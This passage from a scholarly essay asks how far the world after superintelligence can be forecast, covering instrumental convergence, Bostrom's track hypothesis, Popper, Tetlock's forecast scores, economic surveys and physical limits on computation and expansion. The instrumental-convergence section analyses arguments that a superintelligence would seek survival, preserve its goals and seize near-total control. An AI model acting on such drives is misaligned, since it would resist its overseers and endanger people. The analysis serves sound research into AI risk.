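The remaining route is to predict the means a superintelligence will seek, which doesn't require knowing its final goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to prove theorems can both do more if they stay switched on and have plenty of energy. The philosopher John Danaher, introducing the thesis for the IEET, a technology think tank, wrote that it makes superintelligent AIs "slightly more predictable from a human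 standpoint".

Engineering gives the idea some support. In an example from Arbital, which Yampolskiy reproduces, we come across a giant alien machine without knowing what it is for. If it had superconducting cables, we could guess that they were an efficient way of moving electrical power, and so recognize part of an intelligent design. But we would be interpreting a machine that already exists, whereas forecasting would require us to say in advance that the agent will choose to build such a machine.

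In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how much follows if we know nothing about the agent's desires. He first distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to the agent from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them, which also depends on what that would require, the risks and the alternatives. Predicting the agent's behaviour requires the second claim. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failing. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would keep you waiting.

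To test that claim, Gallow represents the agent's desires by a function D that gives a number to every possible world W, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. The agent picks the act A with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all worlds of D(W) times the probability of W if the agent does A. We don't know D, so Gallow treats it as drawn at random, subject to three conditions. First, we expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well on average. Second, our uncertainty is symmetrical around that average. Third, learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

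In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is "acquire resources". With three or more acts, the agent has a small bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers and is usually near the middle. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is a single random number, which is more often very high or very low, and so more often the highest of the options. (For this result Gallow also assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution.) In his example with three acts, the probabilities that the agent prefers each one are 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias may even count against self-improvement, because an agent can't be sure what it will choose after becoming smarter.

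Sequences of choices produce two stronger biases. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days, and the agent must take exactly one. On the first day, it compares that day's prize with the best of the other four. If we know of no difference between the prizes, there is a one in five chance that the first is its favourite, and so an 80% chance that it will wait. Gallow concludes more generally that the agent favours choices that allow more choices later.

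The same reasoning favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its current desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible worlds: it does a with its current desires, b with its current desires, or a with new ones. If all three are equally likely to be the one it likes best, it will keep its desires two times out of three, because it can reach two of the three worlds that way.

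These biases are real, but they fall far short of Bostrom's list. To show that an agent can favour future choices without favouring survival, Gallow imagines one that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Playing can lead to more choices, so the bias favours it. Gallow also stresses that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

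The result about one-off choices may be less damaging to the thesis than it seems, because people want resources for use in later choices, and a one-off choice has none after it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accounts for later choices by describing an agent's situation as the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The larger the set, the more power the agent has. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some more besides, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some risk or loss to do so.

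Survival roughly fits this pattern. A living agent can usually do nothing, and so get much the same lottery as if it were dead, but it also has other options. Real choices seldom fit the pattern so well, because nearly every action closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict an agent's choices if we know nothing about its goals.

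A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. In one situation, an agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. Suppose an agent that is easy to please hates one outcome and likes the other three equally, while one that is hard to please likes only one.

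| Expected utility | Can eliminate one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three good outcomes) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent wants the power to promote them. No fact about which situation is more powerful would therefore tell us what an unknown agent will choose. We would have to know something about the kind of goals it is likely to have.

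The problem mostly goes away when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Even agents that agree on nothing else would find such power attractive, unless they already expect to do very well without it or getting it would require giving up too much. But Tarsney thinks that if future agents live among many others, as people do now, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting them. The thesis is therefore most informative when a singleton is within reach, while competition may be a better guide when there are many powers.

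Seeking power also doesn't have to mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, and whether humans and a superintelligence would be in that position depends again on the superintelligence's goals. It might also dislike seeking power. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about its preferences, we have as much reason to expect it to be drawn to power as to be averse to it. That is fair given the assumption, but developers who train models to avoid seeking power are trying to make aversion more likely.

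*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's argument and concludes that the case for power-seeking may need substantial assumptions of several kinds, including technical ones about how the system works. This seems right, so instrumental convergence supports conditional forecasts. If a superintelligence plans far ahead, has goals that more resources would serve, and can gain nearly complete control without sacrificing too much, it will probably try to gain control. We can predict much less from its intelligence alone, and we certainly can't predict Yampolskiy's universal drive towards greater intelligence.

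### The track hypothesis

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom suggested that somebody who knew the goals of whoever will be in charge might be able to predict nearly everything of importance. Superintelligences with advanced technology would be very good at making the world conform to their values. Each plausible ruling value therefore defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever is valued. Bostrom called the courses of development leading to these states "tracks", and he called the idea that the future consists of such tracks the "track hypothesis". Once events were on a track, they would inexorably approach its end state.

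If the hypothesis is true, a forecaster would only have to list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, rather than trace the history of the next thousand years. Bostrom thought that this list might be fairly short. The forecast resembles the one about Stockfish, with these values in place of the goal of winning and the matter in the colonized part of space in place of the board.

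But a track needs a single ruling value, or at least a settled compromise. Two powers with different values might divide the available resources in any proportion, and each proportion would lead to its own end state. They might also fight. If one superintelligence had many values and weighed them differently in different circumstances, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* would lead one to expect, it might not approach any particular state.

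The ruling value must also stay the same long enough for the world to reach the end state. In 1998 Bostrom considered it obvious that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. Gallow's results give this some support, since keeping one's desires came out best of the items on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is plausible, because an agent is irrational if it has a goal and neglects the means to it, but an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has anything to neglect. Gallow could accept this and still maintain that agents usually have a reason to protect their current goals. But "usually" is a weak guarantee for a forecast over centuries, and goals might also change by accident. Rules or institutions that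 entrench a value early could make it last longer than the agent's rationality alone would.

Finally, as with Bostrom's universe full of pleasure, we could know the ruling value without knowing which arrangement of matter would maximize it. How much this matters depends on the value. Bostrom also imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. That world would be easy to describe, except for details such as the size of the benches. But, as he said, it is hard to imagine why anybody would build such a superintelligence. The goals that people have reasons to choose, such as justice or a good life for everyone, are much harder to translate into a physical arrangement, and even now, people who share these goals disagree about what they require. If we learned that a superintelligence would rule according to what is good for people,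 we could predict that people would survive and that few would be in pain against their will, but we would still know very little about how they would live.

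## New knowledge, faster change and the record of long-range forecasts

Two arguments for a singularity horizon do not depend on any gap between human minds and a superintelligence. One is that nobody can know in advance what researchers, human or artificial, will discover. The other is that forecasts become outdated sooner when the world changes faster. Both also apply to ordinary human history, so the record of past forecasts can help us judge how strong they are.

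### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the first argument its best-known form in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The book attacks theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. Popper reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
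3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The second premise is partly a matter of logic, since anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster invents it by describing one. Popper thought that no predictor, not even a calculating machine, could foresee its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't foresee all its own discoveries either.

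The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Popper wrote that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge may influence them. He also thought that social scientists could test their theories with conditional forecasts, and gave as a useful example the forecast that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand a typhoon. He added that a law of nature can be expressed as a prohibition. The conservation of energy, for example, means that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. New knowledge can overturn a law, but it seldom makes possible what a well-tested law had ruled out. Perpetual motion machines, for instance, remained impossible after Einstein's mechanics replaced Newton's.

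Forecasters can also predict that people will learn something without knowing what they will learn. MacIntyre's forecaster could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. AI developers do something similar with scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call these laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes fail. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how well the next model will predict text before anyone knows which problems it will solve.

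Popper's argument applied in 1957 as much as it will after superintelligence, so it gives no reason to put a horizon at any particular date. It might even stop applying eventually, if some future civilisation learned nearly everything useful there is to learn. The argument supports a horizon only if superintelligence will produce new knowledge much faster than people do, and the case for a horizon then rests mostly on that faster pace.

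### What faster change does to a forecast

Suppose that forecasts about some topic stay useful for thirty years when the world economy grows by 3% a year. The economy grows about 2.4-fold in that time. If forecasts expire after a certain amount of change rather than a certain number of years, then at 30% annual growth they would last about 3.4 years, the time the economy would take to grow 2.4-fold. The range of a forecast would then be roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate.

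This rule can't hold for every topic. For most of history before industrialisation, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year, so the rule implies that a medieval forecaster could see at least 900 years ahead. Someone in 1300 could safely have predicted that most Europeans would still be farming in 1400, but had no way of foreseeing the Black Death. Plagues, wars and succession disputes also make the future hard to predict, and they can happen even when growth is slow.

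Even where the rule holds, it only shortens how far ahead people can forecast, and it doesn't set a fixed date beyond which forecasting is impossible. Someone living three years after superintelligence arrives could still forecast about three years ahead.

The exception is growth whose rate keeps rising. Suppose that output Y grows according to dY/dt = kY², so that the growth rate, g = kY, rises in proportion to output. This is hyperbolic growth, and the equation gives infinite output after 1/g years. Output grows 2.4-fold in about 0.59/g years. A forecaster who can see only as far as a 2.4-fold change can therefore always see about 59% of the way to the date at which the equation breaks down, and never beyond it. At 3% growth, that date is 33 years away and the forecaster can see about twenty years ahead. At 30%, it is a little over three years away and the forecaster can see about two.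 This limit is very similar to Vinge's wall, but deriving it doesn't require assuming minds greater than ours.

But it requires hyperbolic growth to continue, and such growth usually doesn't. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

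Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people within a short time. Several of his reasons also apply to how fast the world would change if superintelligence did arrive. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put in far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems, not the researchers, so more intelligent researchers would face it too.

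That seems right, but it may not slow progress enough to preserve the thirty-year horizon. Suppose progress is proportional to research effort. To fit those 43 years of progress into 4.3, the industry would have needed ten times the effort at the start, and would then have had to nearly double it every year. No company could hire people that fast. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI, which counts better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If AI systems did the research, their numbers could grow fast enough to offset the falling returns for quite a while. Progress would increase less than proportionally, though, because ten times as many researchers duplicate one another's work and still have to wait for experiments.

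Thorstad's other relevant doubt concerns waiting, since a process can't go faster than its slowest steps allow. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster. So the tenfold acceleration that cuts thirty years to three is possible only if no more than a tenth of the work has to proceed at its old pace. If half of it does, the acceleration is at most twofold and the horizon is still at least fifteen years.

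In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They contrast this with "technological determinism", their name for the view that superintelligence will transform society on its own by removing such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out a version of their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

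This helps a forecaster only if people remain a necessary part of the process. As long as human officials approve medicines and human managers reorganise firms, patients will still wait years for a drug that a superintelligence designed in an afternoon. But a firm staffed entirely by AI systems wouldn't have to retrain anybody, and a government run by them could rewrite its procedures overnight. Kapoor and colleagues' view is therefore most convincing for the first years after superintelligence arrives, and for any later period in which people keep the authority to decide. Whether people will keep that authority is one of the things most in doubt.

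### Forecasts that have come due

Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, concludes that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to check. One 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a computer that wins at chess would count. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and seldom had much incentive to be accurate, since even the organisers of the most prominent exercises apparently never checked the results.

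The lack of a baseline is the most serious problem. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. This is impressively close, but we can't tell how much skill it took without knowing how accurate a simple extension of the existing trend would have been. Collections of striking successes or failures are therefore nearly worthless as evidence, though people on both sides of the argument use them.

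Muehlhauser thought the most useful research was by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had once said there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But Tetlock had collected some 25-year forecasts, which he was able to score in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

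Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well, since borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly but do change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Across the two years, 15 forecasters counted as experts on proliferation and nine as experts on borders.

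The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table also shows two mechanical forecasting rules for comparison. One always predicted no change, and the other used the average frequency of change as its probability of change for every question, which was known only afterwards.

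| Average Brier score | No change | Average frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

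In 25-year forecasts, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

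Tetlock and colleagues also report logarithmic scores, which let us estimate how many bits the forecasters gained over the baseline that used the average frequency. Over 25 years, the proliferation experts gained about 0.28 bits per question and the border experts about 0.03. The first gain is useful and the second is close to zero, although both groups were forecasting over the same period of world economic growth. If growth alone determined how far ahead people can forecast, the two subjects should not have differed so much.

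The study acknowledges that it is small, and it describes whatever long-range predictability it found as the result of "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". All the positive cases in the nuclear set come from three countries, so the experts' advantage depends on their having worried about those three. It may also have been luck that no nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. Experts considered one less likely than non-experts did, and they would have scored worse on that question if it had happened (0.85 against 0.73).

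So some people can predict some things 25 years ahead in a world like ours. This counts against any version of Popper's argument that implies all such forecasts are hopeless. It is much weaker evidence about the world after superintelligence, because the experts succeeded by knowing how particular governments behaved, and those governments still existed when the forecasts came due.

### Vinge's own forecasts

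Vinge's 1993 essay also contains forecasts, and most of the time he allowed for them has passed. They have some of the faults Muehlhauser complained of. For example, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 but gave no probability.

He was right about the first date, and the second has not yet passed. In 2026, AI systems can do some things that no human had managed. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. But these systems are not yet superintelligent. If they become so by the end of 2030, Vinge will have been right about the window he set in 1993.

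He also thought that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. His theory passed this test. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has kept growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades.

Vinge's record on unemployment is mixed. He expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs" until the old predictions of true technological unemployment came true. Automation has moved up to higher-level work, at least for tasks, and software now does work that used to require a doctorate. True technological unemployment hasn't followed, though Vinge may just have been early. The evidence review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a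 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark that had little to do with which firms had adopted AI, and other researchers found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three current views, that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones, and adds that all three could happen at once.

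Vinge's forecast of an unexpected trigger for the singularity can't be judged yet. He imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". So far, AI has improved step by step and with much publicity. Vinge did expect the idea of a singularity to become commonplace before the event, and it has. He also thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence, through networks and closer links between people and computers, would be a much easier road to superhumanity than AI alone. That looks wrong for now, because developers have gone much further with AI. However, they trained it on what people had written on the internet, and Vinge thought the internet might reach superhumanity before anything else.

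This is a good record for forecasts made over thirty years ahead, and better than Popper's argument might lead one to expect of forecasts about the growth of knowledge. But they all concern the period leading up to superintelligence, when people are still making the decisions, so Vinge could still be wrong about the horizon even if every one of them is correct.

### Forecasting past human-level AI

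The survey by Karger and colleagues asked what would happen to the American economy if AI became very capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave the probability of three levels of AI capability by 2030:

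- Slow: AI is a capable assistant that can, for example, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and taxis can drive themselves anywhere that people can drive.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish in months or days what used to take years.

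Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario the lowest probability, 12.6%, and the public gave it the highest, 18.1%. These figures may already be out of date, because AI's proof about fluid flow came after the survey closed. Respondents then forecast the economy four times, once taking everything into account and once assuming each scenario. The next table gives the all-things-considered and rapid-scenario medians for 2050. It groups the company staff and the policy researchers together as AI experts.

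| Median forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, all things considered | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Adults in the labour force, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
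| Wealth held by the richest tenth, all things considered | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, rapid scenario | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

These changes are large, but all of them have precedents. For example, growth averaged about 4% between 1951 and 1973. Every group's median is far below the 30% a year that some economic models of full automation allow. If the forecasting horizon shrinks in proportion to the increase in the growth rate, so that doubling growth halves the horizon, a rise from 2.5% to 3.5% would shorten a thirty-year horizon only to about 21 years. The economists' most common reason for not expecting faster growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and computers did. Kapoor and colleagues hold a similar view.

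There are three reasons not to rely heavily on these medians. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The rapid scenario describes machines that surpass people at most tasks, which falls short of superintelligence. And a method that starts from historical averages will tend to predict a future similar to the past, whether or not that prediction is accurate.

The respondents' disagreements are more informative. When the economists assumed the rapid scenario, their combined range of forecasts for 2030 became more than a third wider, both for growth and for participation in the labour force. Under the same scenario, their combined range for participation in 2050 ran from below 45% of adults to nearly 65%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it,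 and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This gives some support to the weak claim, since experts who agreed about the speed of AI progress would still have disagreed about the long-run economy.

More argument may not settle such differences. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side changed the other's views much.

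Recent reviews of method recommend relying less on single numbers. For the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, examined forecasts of when machines will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check its methods. They advise planners to use forecasts to construct scenarios, to ask conditional questions about how different policies would change the outcome, and to fix in advance which observations should make them think again. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, under human direction.)

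Genewein and colleagues explain that a single best estimate is of little use when growth is fast, because errors compound along with the growth. If a forecaster knows only that effective computing power will grow by a factor of 8 to 12 each year, the highest estimate is 1.5 times the lowest after one year and 58 times the lowest after ten. The researchers recommend tracking how much AI research is automated and what might slow it down, because real growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve and nobody knows at what level AI growth will flatten. They also suspect that there will be a series of transformations rather than a single step, which would let people revise their forecasts after each one.

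Tracking of this kind can extend a forecast by a few years at a time, but not to a world where AI is already far beyond human level. Forecasting that world requires claims that do not depend on the speed of progress. Genewein and colleagues consider it certain, for example, that AI will not be omnipotent, however far it advances.

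## Physical and mathematical limits

A more intelligent agent is usually better at finding actions that serve its goals, but intelligence doesn't help when no possible action would achieve a goal. Physical and mathematical limits therefore support forecasts that hold for any agent, whatever its goals or intelligence. For example, Stockfish can't win a chess game with only a king left, and a beginner who knows the rules can predict this as confidently as a grandmaster.

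A forecaster can rely on a limit without following a superintelligence's reasoning or knowing its technology. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd derived a great deal about the limits of future computers from a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light, though he admitted that the attempt might seem futile when nobody knew how engineers would build computers even ten years later. The forecaster still has to be right about the limit, and people have been wrong about limits before.

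### Light, heat and computation

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Nielsen gave one reason to believe this in his 1998 comment. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and there is no evidence that this is possible. Interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg was very confident that no intelligence from Earth will be in the Andromeda galaxy a million years from now. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so even a superintelligence that left today could not arrive by then.

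The speed of light also limits communication between fast minds on Earth. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the planet. To Vinge's imagined prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, that would feel like eighteen and a half hours. Two such minds on opposite sides of the Earth would have to communicate as people do by letter.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to 0, whichever value it held before. The information has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it warms them. The energy this takes is at least

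E = kT ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A civilisation that used all of today's world energy supply, about 20 terawatts, to erase bits at that temperature could erase at most 7 × 10^33 of them a second.

Rolf Landauer showed that only logical operations that lose information have to dissipate energy. Turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses nothing, because you can recover the input from the output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could perform any computation using only reversible steps like this one. According to Lloyd, von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that every logical operation dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. A forecaster who relied on that speculation would have set the limit on computing far too low.

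Lloyd's own bound limits the speed of computation. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a reliably distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Each logical operation requires such a change, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly. A kilogram of matter has an energy (mc²) of 9 × 10^16 joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

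Lloyd warned that there was no guarantee anyone would ever reach this limit. An "ultimate laptop" running at full speed would have to keep the energy of a 21-megaton bomb under perfect control inside a litre. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates ceilings that are lower by three orders of magnitude when many operations run in parallel and by nine when they run one after another. Lloyd's figure is still a valid upper bound if these lower ceilings are correct, so a forecaster could safely rely on it.

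The expansion of space limits how far anything that leaves Earth can ever get. Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to its size today. The greatest distance that light leaving now can cover, measured by where galaxies are today, is

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future.

Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years, according to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). If they did so from today, light leaving now could reach only galaxies that are currently within 12/ln 2, or about 17 billion, light years. Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe are within that distance. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to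 the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

Cosmologists call this boundary our event horizon, and unlike the horizon in Vinge's metaphor, it helps with forecasting. Gravity holds our galaxy and its neighbours together in the Local Group, but every other group is drifting away. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to travel from one group to another. If a civilisation spreads beyond the Local Group, its parts will eventually lose contact permanently, whatever their goals.

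### How long rapid growth can last

The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, 19 trillion times the world's energy use. Energy use would reach that level after only about 44 doublings. The table shows how soon steady growth would reach this and other levels.

| Energy use | Doublings from today | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 6.6 | 156 years | 18 years | 7 years |
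| Roughly the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 305 years | 34 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,030 years | 117 years | 44 years |
| 250 billion Suns, one for each star in the Milky Way | 82 | 1,920 years | 217 years | 82 years |

Growth on Earth has to stop much earlier than growth in the solar system, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Sandberg estimates that the waste heat from using 100 times as much energy would warm the planet by about one degree, even if producing the energy released no carbon dioxide. After energy use had doubled about 13 times, people would be releasing at least as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19% for it to radiate twice as much, which would take the average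 surface temperature from 15°C to roughly 70°C.

Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, since much of the sunlight they use would have warmed the planet anyway. But they can't collect more sunlight than reaches the ground, so they don't raise the limit much. A civilisation that wants to keep doubling its energy use has to move most of its industry into space.

Even there, the last row of the table is impossible, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could collect the energy of all its stars within 2,000 years. If a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it occupies after t years is proportional to t³, so it grows at a rate of 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years, and 0.0003% after a million years. Superintelligence might make growth much faster, but growth would then reach these limits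 sooner.

This argument applies to energy and matter, but not necessarily to wealth. People could keep finding better uses for the same energy. More efficient computers could do more with it, but only up to a point. If a present-day AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second per kilogram, reaching Lloyd's limit would take about 119 doublings, or 240 years at one doubling every two years. No comparable formula exists for how much people can value what computers do.

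### Dyson spheres and the colonisation wave

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, spreading into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the upper limit on the wave's speed. The rest of the prediction requires that a superintelligence could start such a wave and would want to.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined whether a civilization could spread between galaxies. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what engineers could plausibly build one day. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, such as self-replication, and to automate any task people can perform.

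Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers machines that mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where factories turn it into more collectors. These beam energy back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle all of Mercury in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

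The sphere then powers launchers that fire self-replicating probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket to slow down on arrival and a replicator to build whatever comes next.

| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
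| Time to collect the energy, 30-gram replicators | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time to collect the energy, 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The six-hour figure in "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this weight partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak, but nobody has built such a replicator. A detailed 1980 design that used much more conservative technology weighs 500 tonnes, and substituting it increases the six hours to 11,400 years. That delay would matter greatly to anyone alive at the time but is negligible compared with a journey of billions of years. So the calculation is much better evidence about how far a civilisation could eventually spread than about how soon it could start.

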